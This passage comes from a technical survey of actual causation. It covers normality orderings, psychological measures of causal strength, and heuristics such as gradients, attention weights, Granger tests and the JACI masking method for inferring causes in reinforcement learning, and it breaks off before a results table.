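To apply this to the pusher, suppose that obstacle positions 501 and 502, just in front of the block, are atypical. All other obstacle positions are equally typical, and so are all pusher positions. In this table, each world lists the positions of the pusher, obstacle and block in that order:

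| Actual world | Best witness for the pusher | Best witness for the obstacle | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 499, 200, 501 | 300, 200, 500 (equally normal) | 499, 501, 500 (less normal) | Pusher |
| 499, 501, 500 | None | 499, 200, 501 (more normal) | Obstacle |
| 500, 502, 501 | 300, 502, 500 (equally normal) | 500, 200, 502 (more normal) | Both, with the obstacle graded higher |

In the first row, the only world that could make the distant obstacle a cause is less normal than the actual one, so the obstacle is no longer a cause. In the second, the obstacle prevents the push and is the only cause of the block staying at 500, because no other pusher position would have moved the block. In the third, the obstacle stops the push one place early. Both positions are causes of where the block ends up, but the obstacle's best witness is more normal because it moves the obstacle back to a typical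 place.

These answers match common sense, but they depend on which positions we called typical. If we had judged typicality by frequency, and the obstacle was equally likely to be at any position, 501 would be as typical as 200. The witness in the first row would then count, and the distant obstacle would again be a cause. The ordering excludes the distant obstacle only because we put 501 and 502 in a separate class. We did that because an obstacle there can stop the block, so choosing the classes required already knowing when the obstacle matters.

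Which factors count as causes also depends on what is normal in the setting. If warehouse staff usually left a crate at 501, the witness in the first row would be more normal than the actual world, and the crate's being elsewhere would count as a cause of the block's movement. Similarly, Halpern and Hitchcock argue that oxygen is not a cause of an ordinary fire, because a world without oxygen is very abnormal, but that it can be a cause of a fire in a laboratory chamber that normally contains none.

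The rule can remove causes that people would want to keep. A reviewer of Halpern and Hitchcock's paper imagined a dam that holds in abnormally heavy rain and saves a town from flooding. If dams typically hold, a world in which this one breaks is less normal, so its holding is not a cause of the town's escape. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest making typicality conditional, since it would not be atypical for a dam to break in such rain. That may work for the dam, but it doesn't help with a robot whose gripper almost never slips. Any world where the gripper slips is atypical, so its grip does not count as a cause of the block staying in the air, and nothing else about the situation is unusual in a way that would make slipping typical. A learner that attended only to causes might then ignore a factor it needs to control.

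Grading causes by normality can give less weight to those many steps before the outcome. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a lit match that ignites a cask of rum on a ship. The ship burns, its insurer suffers a large loss, and a ruined insurance executive kills himself. For the match to lead to his death, there had to be rum nearby, other flammable material, a policy with that insurer and an unstable executive, all of which they treat as atypical. For the insurer's loss to lead to his death, only the unstable executive was needed, so the loss has a more normal best witness and is the better cause. This ranking depends on the 2005 definition, which allows the witness for the loss to leave out the match and the rum. The 2015 definition keeps both in that witness, so the loss no longer ranks above the match.

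### Causal strength by sampling

Psychologists have studied normality for a different reason: to predict how strongly people will agree that an event was a cause. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) reviews three effects. The first, abnormal inflation, is that when an outcome needs two events, people are more inclined to call one of them a cause if it is abnormal.

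The best-known example comes from a study by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser. In their story, administrative assistants may take pens from a receptionist's desk, but professors are supposed to buy their own. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down a message. Both actions were necessary for the problem to occur, so both are but-for causes. But when people rated their agreement that each person caused the problem, on a scale from −3 to +3, the average was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant. Halpern and Hitchcock report a later replication on a scale from 1 to 7, which found a smaller difference, 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. When the story allowed professors to take pens, the averages were 3.0 for the professor and 3.53 for the assistant.

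The second effect is supersession, in which the abnormality of one event makes another seem less of a cause. In one study, a player wins if a coin comes up heads and two dice total more than a set number. People gave the coin less credit for the win when the dice had to total more than 11 than when they had to total more than 2. The third finding is that supersession disappears when either the coin or the dice alone would be enough to win.

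Icard and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people imagine alternatives at random, and imagine normal ones more often. Icard and Knobe (2016), in *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity*, had proposed the same mechanism a year earlier. If the candidate cause C is absent from the imagined case, the person checks whether C was necessary. If C is present, the person checks whether it was sufficient. The strength of C is the probability that a check succeeds:

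κ = P(C = 0) · N + P(C = 1) · S

N is the probability that the outcome does not occur if C is set to 0 and everything else that could affect the outcome stays as it was. S is the probability that the outcome occurs if C is set to 1 and the other factors vary according to their own probabilities.

Suppose the outcome needs both C and another event A, and both happened. Then N is 1 and S is P(A), the probability of A, so

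κ = 1 − P(C) + P(C) · P(A)

If either event would have been enough, N is 0 and S is 1, so κ = P(C). The probability of a total above 2 is 35/36 and that of a total above 11 is 1/36, which gives these strengths:

| Rule for winning | Total needed | Strength of the coin | Strength of the dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and the total | Above 2 | 0.986 | 0.514 |
| Heads and the total | Above 11 | 0.514 | 0.986 |
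| Heads or the total | Above 2 | 0.500 | 0.972 |
| Heads or the total | Above 11 | 0.500 | 0.028 |

The first two rows reproduce abnormal inflation for the dice and supersession for the coin, and the coin's strength is the same in the last two rows. The fall in the dice's strength from 0.972 to 0.028 is a new prediction. When either event is enough to produce the outcome, people should give an unlikely event less credit than a likely one. Icard and colleagues call this effect abnormal deflation and found it in two new experiments. The finding is better evidence for their measure than the first three effects, because they already knew about those when they designed it.

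The formula extends to the pusher if we replace "C = 0" with "any position other than the actual one". If every position is equally likely and the pusher and obstacle vary independently, the strengths are:

| What happened | Pusher | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Pusher at 499, obstacle at 200, block ends at 501 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Pusher at 499, obstacle at 501, block stays at 500 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

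In this example, the measure gives the intended answers without anyone declaring 501 atypical, because it depends on how many of the alternatives would have changed the outcome. It still needs a cut-off below which a factor doesn't count. A cut-off of zero would not work, because the obstacle also scores about 0.001 when the pusher is at 300, even though no position of the obstacle makes any difference then. That score comes from the sufficiency term, since the block usually stays at 500 wherever the obstacle is.

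Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, also start from imagined alternatives, but they measure how strongly the cause and the outcome are correlated across them. A distant obstacle scores close to zero, because nearly all its possible moves leave the block where it was. When an outcome needs two independent events, C and A, and the alternatives follow the ordinary probabilities, the correlation between C and the outcome is

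r = √[ P(A) · (1 − P(C)) / (1 − P(A) · P(C)) ]

When both events are needed, r for the coin is 0.973 if the dice must total more than 2 and 0.119 if they must total more than 11, so this measure also predicts supersession. When either event is enough, the two values swap, so the measure predicts that people will give the coin more credit if the dice were unlikely to succeed. The studies that Icard and colleagues review found no such difference. Quillien and Lucas assume that people imagine alternatives close to what actually happened, which makes the predicted difference smaller but does not eliminate it.

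*Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) compared the leading models with a new one, the Exogenous Sampler, on a realistic situation with both near and remote causes. The new model did as well as the leading ones, but all of them fell short in some respect. So there is good evidence that normality affects causal judgments, but it is less clear which calculation, if any, people carry out when they make these judgments.

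### Statistical and prescriptive norms

"Normal" can describe what usually happens or what ought to happen. Icard and colleagues call these statistical and prescriptive norms. A sunny winter in Oregon would violate a statistical norm. A police officer who denies suspects their rights violates a prescriptive norm, even if most officers do the same. Halpern and Hitchcock also include norms of proper functioning, such as how a heart or a car engine is supposed to work.

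The two kinds of norm have similar effects on people's judgments, but frequency alone doesn't explain the prescriptive effect. In one version of the pen story, assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while professors always took them despite not being allowed to. People still tended to blame the professor. In another study, on abortion and euthanasia, people with opposing moral views gave opposing answers about what had caused the outcome.

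Researchers disagree about why. People may be judging blame when the experimenter asks about causes, or they may want to find fault with someone they disapprove of. In *Following the FAD*, ordinary people's reports on several variations of a simple scenario did not fit the 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition or Halpern and Hitchcock's extension of it. The paper argues that the extension can be made to fit by drawing on the view that people attribute causes much as they attribute responsibility.

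The distinction matters because a machine can estimate statistical norms from data but usually has to get prescriptive ones from people. Suppose workers leave a trolley in a robot's path every day, against the rules. The trolley is statistically normal, but a supervisor who asks why the robot stopped would probably want to hear about it. The robot has no obvious use for the rule when learning to push blocks, but it would need to know the rule to give the explanation the supervisor expects.

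### The case against defaults

A default is what we assume when we have no other information, such as that nobody has poisoned the coffee. *Cause without Default* (Blanchard and Schaffer, 2017) argues that theories of actual causation do not need defaults. It attributes the puzzling verdicts to badly chosen causal models, and treats the effect of norms on people's judgments as a matter of psychology rather than part of causation itself.

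The bodyguard case supports them. Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that one can solve it without an ordering, by adding a variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison. Let this variable be R:

R = ¬N ∧ B

V = N ∨ R

The assassin held back, so there was no poison to neutralise and R was 0. With R held at 0, the victim would die if the assassin used the poison, so the assassin's restraint is a cause by itself under the 2015 definition. AC3 therefore rules out the larger group that contained the antidote, and the antidote is not part of any cause. Halpern and Hitchcock describe this solution as arguably preferable to their own.

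But adding variables does not help with the distant obstacle. If we add one for whether the obstacle is in the way, moving the obstacle to 501 still changes this variable and stops the block. The obstacle therefore still passes the but-for test, with an empty witness set, and no further variable between the obstacle and the block can change that. The modeller could instead remove 501 from the obstacle's possible positions on the grounds that it isn't a serious possibility. But deciding what counts as a serious possibility is much like deciding what is normal, and without 501 the model could no longer describe a blocked push.

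A defender of Blanchard and Schaffer's position could accept that the obstacle is a cause and treat ignoring it as a separate decision. The disagreement is then mostly about where to put normality, because a learner would still need it to decide what to ignore. Defaults also have a drawback, which is that two people with different norms can disagree about what caused an event even if they agree on all the equations. Halpern and Hitchcock had already argued that this is acceptable. They regard the equations as objective, and in *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) they call the causal model "the objective core of causation". They see actual causation as a more specialised notion that people use to assign responsibility after the fact. A lawyer who calls an action abnormal has to give reasons, and others can challenge them. The debate remains open, and *Causation, Production,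 and Dependence* develops a later theory in which every causal model specifies which values are defaults.

### What an agent would need

To use a normality ordering, an agent would need the environment's equations, or a good enough model of them, to work out what would happen in each alternative world. It would also need the ordering itself. The discrete pusher has 1,002,001 combinations of pusher and obstacle positions, so there are about 500 billion pairs of worlds to compare. A compact rule such as "obstacles are rarely at 501 or 502" avoids listing the pairs, but someone has to supply such a rule for every factor. Halpern acknowledged in 2008 that it may be infeasible to provide a complete ranking when a scenario has many variables. Chuck and colleagues consider it impractical to specify an ordering by hand in large continuous environments, and say that earlier work does not explain how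 to learn one.

The agent could estimate probabilities from its own experience and use the sampling measure, but these probabilities would depend on how it had behaved. The causes of the same transition could therefore change when the policy changed, which cannot happen under the original definitions.

Suppose that in every training run the obstacle stood at 200 and the pusher started from 499. Both positions then have a probability of 1, so the necessity term disappears from the formula. The block always ended at 501, so the sufficiency term is 1 for both. Their scores, which differed by a factor of about a thousand when positions varied, are now the same. A policy is most likely to become causally confused about the obstacle under these conditions, so the agent would need varied experience, or outside knowledge of what is normal, before the measure could help.

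## Obstacles to applying the definitions in continuous environments, and the heuristics used instead

Looking up alternatives in a table of outcomes is enough to find the actual causes in the discrete pusher. A robot pushing a real block has no such table, its state consists of real numbers, the equations are unknown, and the only data is a record of what happened. Each of these differences makes the definitions harder to apply in a different way, and most researchers in reinforcement learning use simpler tests instead.

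### Equations and the length of the search

The Halpern-Pearl definitions require a complete set of structural equations. *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) describes how Amjad Ibrahim and others encoded the definition in 2019 for a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. In 2020, Ibrahim and Alexander Pretschner rewrote the search as an integer linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, to find the smallest cause. Both approaches need the complete equations and accept only two-valued variables, so the pusher's position alone would take ten variables.

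Even with known equations, the search can be long. NP is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer comes with evidence that one can check quickly. The hardest problems in the class are called NP-complete, and no known method solves them quickly in every case. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, compare the 2001 and 2005 definitions:

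| Definition | Candidate with one variable | Candidate with any number of variables |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | NP-complete if all variables have two values, Σ₂ᴾ-complete otherwise | The same, because causes never need more than one variable |
| 2005 | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | D₂ᴾ-complete |

Σ₂ᴾ, which is believed to be harder than NP, contains problems of deciding whether some choice of one thing makes a condition hold for every choice of another. The safeguards in the older definitions have this form, because they require a set of imagined changes under which the outcome still occurs for every way of resetting some variables to their actual values. D₂ᴾ adds a second question of similar difficulty, which is whether any smaller part of the candidate would also qualify.

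Halpern reports that the 2015 definition, which has no separate safeguard to check, has lower complexity than either earlier definition. A single-variable cause can be confirmed by giving one alternative value and one witness set and solving the equations once, so the problem is in NP. Reyd and colleagues call it NP-complete. For candidates with several variables, AC3 also requires ruling out every smaller subset.

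These results describe the worst case as the number of variables grows. Checking a single transition is easier because it needs no witness set, so a factor with 1,001 possible positions takes at most 1,000 evaluations. But real factors have many more possible values. An object's position and velocity in three dimensions are six numbers, so with only 100 possible values for each, the object has a trillion possible states. Testing groups of objects multiplies the number of evaluations further.

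With real numbers, trying every alternative is impossible. Suppose the pusher and obstacle can be anywhere between 0 and 1000. If the pusher's position p is between 498 and 500 and the obstacle's position o is at least 501, let the block end at

Y = min(p + 2, o − 1)

An obstacle below 501 has no effect, which agrees with the discrete table at whole numbers. With the pusher at 499, the obstacle makes a difference only between 501 and 502, a thousandth of its range. This is clear from the formula, but someone who can only run a simulator and tries 1,000 random obstacle positions would miss that interval about 37% of the time. Random trials can prove that the obstacle is a cause, but they can't rule it out, however many are run.

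Reyd and colleagues propose an approximate search that doesn't require the equations, only an "oracle", such as a simulator, for checking whether the outcome still occurs after an intervention. The algorithm first changes one variable at a time. It then keeps the most promising interventions, extends each by changing another variable or holding one at its actual value, and repeats. In the bottle example, the algorithm identifies Suzy's throw at the second step, with BH held at 0, and discards the pair of throws.

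In experiments, the search approximated the full set of causes even in models with randomness and more than two values per variable. It still requires discrete variables, and someone has to design the score used to pick promising interventions. For the distant obstacle, a score based only on the block's final position would be useless, because every discrete obstacle position except 501 leaves the block in the same place.

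### When two outcomes count as different

Under the definitions, any change in the outcome counts, however small. In the continuous pusher example, an obstacle at 501.999 stops the block at 500.999 instead of 501, so the obstacle is a but-for cause of the block's exact position. On a real table, footsteps across the room may also shift the block by a tiny amount, which would make them causes too.

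An obvious repair is to add a tolerance ε and require that

‖f(x′, c) − y‖ > ε

for some alternative value x′, where c again stands for the actual values of the other factors. This removes the footsteps but doesn't solve the problem of the distant obstacle. With the pusher at 499, the obstacle at 200 and a tolerance of 0.1, the interval in which the obstacle would matter shrinks from 501–502 to 501–501.9, and the obstacle is still a cause. A tolerance of 1 removes it. But the pusher can't change the block's final position by more than 1 either, so the block's movement is left with no cause at all.

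A tolerance can also hide effects that add up. If a draught moves a puck by 0.01 on every step and the tolerance is 0.05, the draught never counts as a cause of the puck's position after a single step, even though it moves the puck by 1 unit over 100 steps. The right tolerance also depends on the units, so one chosen for positions in metres may make no sense for angles in degrees.

Another solution is to describe the outcome as an event that either happens or doesn't, such as "the block passed 500.5". Then an obstacle at 501.2 is a cause of the block's failure to pass, while one at 501.999 makes no difference. This is often sensible, but someone has to choose the event, and the causes depend on that choice.

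Randomness requires a similar threshold, because an intervention may change only the probability of the outcome. Reyd and colleagues treat an intervention as preventing the outcome if the outcome's probability falls below a chosen threshold. To save time, their algorithm repeats the simulation mainly for interventions that put the probability close to that threshold.

### Asking a learned model about unfamiliar states

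A learner without equations or a simulator can train a forward model, which predicts the next state from the current one, and use it to predict what would have happened if the state had been different. This works poorly where the model has no data. If the obstacle stood at 200 throughout training, the model has no basis for predicting the effect of an obstacle at 501.

Chuck and colleagues found that networks trained on observations often performed poorly on counterfactual values, which they attribute to overfitting. Some of these values also produced impossible states. In a game like Breakout, where a ball bounces off a paddle to hit bricks, giving the ball a random position may put it inside a brick.

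Such errors matter more under these definitions because a single alternative is enough to establish a cause. Suppose a model wrongly predicts a changed outcome for 1% of alternatives, and its errors are independent. After testing 1,000 alternatives, the probability of at least one false change is over 99.99%. A more thorough search therefore finds more false causes. Restricting the search to normal alternatives would help, but nobody can write a normality ordering for a continuous space by hand.

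Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the search to one alternative, in which the object is absent. Factor i interacts with factor j if

p(s′ⱼ | s) ≠ p(s′ⱼ | s ∘ sᵢ)

where s′ⱼ is the observed next value of factor j and s ∘ sᵢ is the same state with factor i removed. In practice, they compare the logarithms of the two probabilities and infer an interaction if removing the factor lowers the figure by more than a threshold. For the pusher, this gives the intended answers. Removing an obstacle at 200 changes nothing, while removing one at 501 lets the block through.

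The test assumes that every factor can be absent, which is true of a block but not of a room's temperature. The forward model must also have learned what happens without the object, for example from episodes with different sets of objects. Otherwise, it may give the observed outcome a low probability just because its training data included few or no empty tables, and the test will detect an interaction that didn't happen. The 2025 paper reduces this risk by retraining the model with the interactions inferred so far.

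### Theories of continuous change

For simplicity, Halpern assumes finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values. The three conditions still make sense if a variable can take any real value, though they are harder to check. But the definition can fail if there are infinitely many variables, such as one for an object's position at each instant.

Suppose that every switch in an infinite row is on, and that an alarm sounds if infinitely many of them are on. Silencing the alarm requires turning off all but a finite number of switches. Any group of switches that would silence it would still do so with one switch left out. No group is therefore minimal, as AC3 requires, so the alarm has no actual cause.

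*Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables* (Halpern and Peters, 2021) extends structural causal models to such cases. According to *Towards Root Cause Analysis in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Mehmood, 2025), these generalised models can represent hybrid systems, in which some changes are sudden and others continuous. The models permit only specified interventions, and the language for describing them can refer explicitly to only countably many values and interventions. They can represent what would happen under an intervention, but they do not include a definition of actual cause, as *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) points out.

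Khan and colleagues propose a definition of actual cause for hybrid systems. They use the situation calculus, a logic for describing how a sequence of actions changes the world. In the older, discrete form of the calculus, the primary cause of an effect is the action that made it true, provided that no later action made it false again. This doesn't work for delayed effects. In an example from Mehmood, a pipe bursts at a nuclear power plant and the core gradually overheats. If the pipe bursts at noon, an operator makes a phone call at 12:10 and the core passes 1,000 degrees at 12:20, the phone call is the last action before the effect but has nothing to do with it.

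The 2026 definition therefore uses "contexts", which are conditions under which a quantity changes according to a particular law. Contexts for the same quantity can't overlap. To find the cause, one identifies the stage of the history in which the temperature passed 1,000, then the context that held at that stage, and then the action that brought about that context. Here the context is that the pipe has burst, so the cause is the burst.

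Khan and colleagues connect this with counterfactuals through a modified but-for test. Removing the first pipe burst alone may not prevent the core from overheating, because a second pipe might have burst at 12:05 as a backup cause. The test therefore replaces the cause and all its backups with actions that do nothing. They prove that the effect then disappears, provided that none of the relevant contexts held at the start and the remaining actions are still possible. If the context in force had held from the start, there may be no primary cause.

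This solves the problem of delay, but it requires a complete logical description of the actions and the laws of continuous change. It also covers only direct causes of conditions on a single quantity. Only actions can be causes, and an obstacle that has always been on the line performs none, so the definition excludes it not only when it is far away but even when it blocks the push.

### Contact and distance

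Reinforcement learning researchers usually want to know which factors influenced a particular object in a particular transition. Chuck and colleagues note that researchers had tested most methods for finding such interactions by how well an agent learned when using them, without measuring how often the inferred interactions were correct.

The simplest method uses distance:

bᵢ = 1[‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ < d]

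Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the positions of two objects and d is a chosen distance. The symbol 1[·] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the values of bᵢ form a mask. Some simulators report contacts directly, so there is no need to choose d. Neither version needs a learned model, and both work well when objects affect each other only by touching.

Distance fails even for the discrete pusher. An obstacle at 502 stops the block one place early when the pusher is at 500, but has no effect when the pusher is at 499. The obstacle is two places from the block's starting position in both cases, so no value of d gives the right answer in both. A designer could write a rule that accounts for the pusher's movement, but would then be specifying the physics by hand. Distance doesn't help with the chatbot and its engineer, and a rule based on contact would miss a magnet or a remote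 control.

### Gradients

ELDEN, an exploration method that Wang, Hu and colleagues published in 2023, trains a forward model f and measures how quickly its prediction changes with each factor:

bᵢ = 1[‖∂f/∂sᵢ‖₁ > τ]

Here ∂f/∂sᵢ is the rate of change of f with respect to sᵢ, ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of its components, and τ is a threshold. The calculation uses only the observed state, so the model doesn't have to predict what would happen in states far from it.

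In the continuous pusher example, using the true equation instead of a model gives a derivative of 1 for the pusher at 499 and 0 for the obstacle at 200, so the method excludes the distant obstacle without a normality ordering. However, it relies on small changes being representative of larger ones. Suppose a robot opens a door by pressing a large button. Moving its finger a millimetre makes no difference, so the gradient is zero, even though the door would have stayed shut if the finger had been a metre away.

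Choosing the threshold τ is also difficult, since measuring a factor in millimetres instead of metres makes its gradient a thousand times smaller. Chuck and colleagues set τ to the midpoint between the average gradient for known causes and the average for non-causes, but an agent in a new environment wouldn't know which factors were causes. Even with τ chosen this way, a single threshold worked less well as the number of causes increased. ELDEN also penalises large gradients during training to keep the model from becoming sensitive to factors it doesn't need, but this made no significant difference when Chuck and colleagues tried it.

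### Attention weights

Pitis and colleagues used the weights inside an attention network, which combines its inputs in weighted averages. Each average comes from a separate "head", and the weights within a head add up to 1. If aᵢᵏ is the weight that head k gives to factor i, and there are H heads, the test is

bᵢ = 1[(1/H) · Σₖ aᵢᵏ > τ]

The attention-weight heuristic assumes that a factor with a large weight influences the outcome. A factor with no weight can't affect the prediction, but a factor with a large weight may not affect it either. An attention head computes Σᵢ aᵢ · v(sᵢ), where aᵢ is the weight on factor sᵢ and v turns each factor into a vector. If the obstacle's vector and all the weights are the same wherever the obstacle is, its position doesn't affect the result, even if its weight is 0.9.

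The weights may also be too similar to distinguish causes from other factors. With five factors, a head can give each a weight of 0.2. Chuck and colleagues often saw this pattern and added a training penalty to make the heads more selective, but it helped only somewhat. When they counted a factor as a cause if at least one head attended to it, every factor qualified. They suggest that their networks may have had too little training data, because they used hundreds of thousands of examples while many well-known attention networks train on trillions.

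### Sampled counterfactuals

A forward model can also predict the outcome for a random sample of alternatives. Let s⁽ⁿ⁾ be the observed state with factor i replaced by the nth of N random values. Then

bᵢ = 1[(1/N) · Σₙ ‖f(s⁽ⁿ⁾) − y‖₁ > τ]

where y is the observed outcome. (Chuck and colleagues leave out "− y" in their printed formula but include the comparison in their description.) Like Icard and colleagues' measure of causal strength, this test averages over the alternatives, so almost any threshold separates the discrete pusher (0.999) from the distant obstacle (0.001).

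The method assumes that the random values are possible and that the model is accurate for them, so it has all the problems of querying a learned model. It can also fail even with a perfect model, because it changes only one factor at a time. In the rocket example, each thruster scores 0 because the other is enough for the launch, and the distant bird scores 0.001, so any threshold that includes the thrusters also includes the bird.

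### Mutual information with the action

Seitzer and colleagues measure how much the agent's action affects an object. For object j in state s, they use the conditional mutual information between the action A and the object's next state S′ⱼ:

I(S′ⱼ; A | S = s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · D_KL( P(S′ⱼ | s, a) ‖ P(S′ⱼ | s) )

D_KL measures how much the probability distribution for a particular action differs from the average distribution over all the actions the agent might take. If the action makes no difference to the object, the two distributions are the same and D_KL is zero. For continuous actions, one can estimate the sum by sampling actions and using a learned model of the probabilities.

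Suppose the pusher is at 499, the way is clear, and the agent pushes or waits with equal probability. The block ends at 501 if the agent pushes and at 500 if it waits, so the action provides one bit of information about the block's final position. If the pusher is at 300, or an obstacle is at 501, the action provides none. The measure therefore identifies the states in which the agent can control the block.

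But the score measures whether the agent could influence the object, not whether it did, so an agent at 499 that chose to wait gets the same score as one that pushed. The score also depends on how often the agent takes each action. If it pushes 99% of the time, the score falls from 1 bit to 0.08, although pushing has the same effect as before. Sampling actions evenly avoids this. A more basic limit is that the measure covers only the action's influence, so it can't show whether the obstacle influenced the block.

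### Comparing two predictors

The economist Clive Granger proposed that one series of events causes another, in a limited sense, if its past improves predictions of the other. Chuck, Black and colleagues adapted this idea in 2023 in *Granger-Causal Hierarchical Skill Discovery*. They train a passive model f, which sees only an object's current state y, and an active model g, which also sees a candidate cause x. In its simplest form, the test infers an interaction when the active model's prediction of the next state y′ is clearly better:

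b = 1[‖f(y) − y′‖ − ‖g(y, x) − y′‖ > τ]

When a block is at rest at 500, the passive model predicts that it will stay there. If the pusher is at 499 and the path is clear, the active model predicts that the block will move to 501. It does, so the test detects an interaction. If the pusher is at 300, both models predict 500 and there is no interaction. Chuck and colleagues state this rule backwards in an appendix to their 2024 paper, where they associate an interaction with equal predictions.

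This test doesn't require predictions for states that never occurred. But it checks one candidate at a time, so it can miss causes that have an effect only in combination. If it takes two pushers to move a heavy block, a model with only one of them as input can't predict whether the block will move.

The test can also mistake correlation for influence. In the example of the car with a brake light on its dashboard, an active model that sees both the light and the car's speed can predict when the driver will slow down, but a passive model that sees only the speed can't. The test would therefore count the light as a cause of the slowing, which is the same mistake the imitator makes.

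### Learned masks

De Haan and colleagues' mask hid the same factors in every state. Neural contextual decomposition, which Hwang, Kwak and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a mask that can change from state to state. One network gives the probability qᵢ(s) of showing factor i in state s, and the forward model receives only the factors that the resulting mask m lets through:

mᵢ ~ Bernoulli(qᵢ(s))

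ŷ = f(s ⊙ m)

The first line sets mᵢ to 1 with probability qᵢ(s) and to 0 otherwise. The predicted outcome is ŷ. Ordinary gradient descent can't adjust a choice between 0 and 1, so training uses a smooth approximation. In principle, such a mask could show the obstacle when it is in the block's way and hide it otherwise.

The method assumes that the state space has regions in which the outcome is independent of some factors, and that prediction errors are enough to find them. According to Chuck and colleagues, its training has no regularisation, such as a penalty for showing more factors than necessary. The model can therefore predict as well with a mask that always shows every factor as with any other, so the mask may never hide the obstacle. Related work by Hwang and others in the same year adds regularisation and assigns states to a limited set of learned codes.

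Even a penalty on mask size doesn't determine which of two equally informative factors the network keeps. If the brake pedal and the brake light always agree in the data, a mask that shows only the light predicts the car's speed as well as one that shows only the pedal, and both get the same penalty because they are the same size.

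## Learning actual causes from data

Neural contextual decomposition learns a mask for each state but does not penalize the mask for passing unnecessary factors to the forward model. Chuck and colleagues add this penalty in JACI (Joint Optimization for Actual Cause Inference), their 2024 method for inferring actual causes from recorded transitions. The factors that JACI's mask passes to the forward model in a state are the inferred causes for that transition.

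### The definition behind the masks

JACI approximates functional actual cause (FAC), the definition from the same paper. FAC assigns a mask to every possible state. The states that share a mask must form an invariant preimage, so any two of them with the same values for the shown factors must have the same outcome. As in earlier definitions, some other value of the shown factors must also lead to a different outcome. Of all the assignments that meet these conditions, FAC uses one that minimises

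Σₖ |Iₖ| · |bₖ|

where |Iₖ| is the number of states that share the kth mask and |bₖ| is the number of factors that mask shows. The sum is the total number of factors shown across all states.

In the discrete pusher, the mask can include only the pusher in nearly every state, adding the obstacle only when the obstacle is at 501, or when it is at 502 and the pusher is at 500. With these masks, the pusher is the only cause when it is at 499 and the obstacle is at 200. An obstacle at 501 would have stopped the block, but that state has a different mask, so FAC ignores it when checking whether the pusher's position was sufficient. The masks replace a normality ordering, because masks with fewer factors cover more states.

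However, minimising the sum does not always give this answer. Chuck and colleagues checked every assignment of masks to states in a smaller example, where a mover has four positions and an obstacle has three. The mover advances one place unless the obstacle is there. With twelve states and four masks, there are 4¹² assignments, or about 17 million. One of the assignments with the lowest sum made the obstacle the only cause of the mover's step from 0 to 1, even though the obstacle was at 2, out of the way.

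They excluded such answers by adding another condition: when the listed factors keep their values, at most a chosen share of the other factors' values may change the outcome. Half of the mover's positions change the outcome when the obstacle is fixed at 2, while a third of the obstacle's positions change it when the mover is fixed at 0. A limit between a third and a half therefore rejects the obstacle and keeps the mover. With this condition, the search listed the obstacle only in the states where it blocked the mover. JACI, which replaces the search with two neural networks, does not include the condition.

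### Two networks trained in turn

One network, h, receives the whole state s and produces a mask. The other, f, is a forward model that receives the mask and the factors it shows, and predicts the outcome y. For N recorded transitions, training minimises

Σᵢ ( |h(sᵢ)| + β · ‖f(sᵢ, h(sᵢ)) − yᵢ‖ )

where |h(sᵢ)| is the number of factors shown in the ith state and β sets the weight of the prediction error. Showing one more factor lowers the total only if it reduces the error by more than 1/β. If β is 5, for example, the reduction has to exceed 0.2.

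Training repeats three steps:

1. Use h to choose a mask for each state in a batch.
2. Adjust f to reduce the prediction error with those masks.
3. Adjust h to reduce the whole objective, leaving f as it is.

During training, h outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each factor. As in neural contextual decomposition, this number is the probability of showing the factor. Unlike that method, JACI also multiplies the factor's signal by this number when the factor is shown.

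Chuck and colleagues found that a fixed β often failed, however carefully they chose it. They argue that when f predicts badly, hiding more information is counterproductive, so they let the weight depend on the error:

β = β̂ · e^(−error)

Here β̂ is a constant between 1 and 10. As printed, the formula does the opposite of what the paper describes. With β̂ at 5, the weight on the prediction error is 4.5 when the error is 0.1 and only 0.7 when the error is 2, so large errors make short masks relatively more important. The formula would match the description if the weight multiplied the mask size instead. The paper's table of settings lists β̂ as a "lasso rate", which usually means a penalty on the number or size of a model's inputs, so the mistake may be only in how the objective is written.

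The objective does not test necessity, which would require changing a shown factor and checking that the outcome also changed. Chuck and colleagues decided against such a test because its results would come from an imperfect model and could make training unstable. Instead, h applies the same small network to every factor, combining that factor's own value with a summary of the whole state. They say this structure biases each mask entry towards depending on its factor's value, which encourages necessity but does not guarantee it.

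Training can also get stuck with a mask that hides everything or one that shows everything. If h hides every factor, f learns to predict an average outcome without learning to use any factor, so showing one brings little immediate benefit. If h shows every factor, f comes to rely on all of them, so hiding one is likely to raise the error at first. To avoid both problems, Chuck and colleagues started h at a tenth of f's learning rate and updated the two networks alternately. They report that the results are sensitive to several of these settings. Someone who doesn't already know the causes couldn't measure the error rate needed to tune these settings.

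### Tests against known causes

Chuck and colleagues' Random Vectors environments have no space, objects or contact. Each variable is a list of numbers between −1 and 1, usually four of them. In simplified form, the outcome y depends on a candidate cause x and a background variable p as follows:

y = C·p, if D·[x, p] ≤ τ

y = A·x + B·p, otherwise

A, B, C and D hold fixed weights, and τ is a threshold. The answer key counts x as a cause only when the second line applies. When the first line applies, x may still pass the but-for test, because another value of x could have exceeded the threshold. The key therefore depends on FAC being right, and the experiment measures how well a method recovers the causes that FAC identifies.

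The other two environments are closer to ordinary reinforcement learning tasks. In 2D Pushing, a pusher moves a block around a small square area with three obstacles. In Mini-Breakout, a ball bounces off a paddle, walls and three bricks. The answer key for both comes from the simulator, which reports when objects interact. The following are the percentages of wrong answers:

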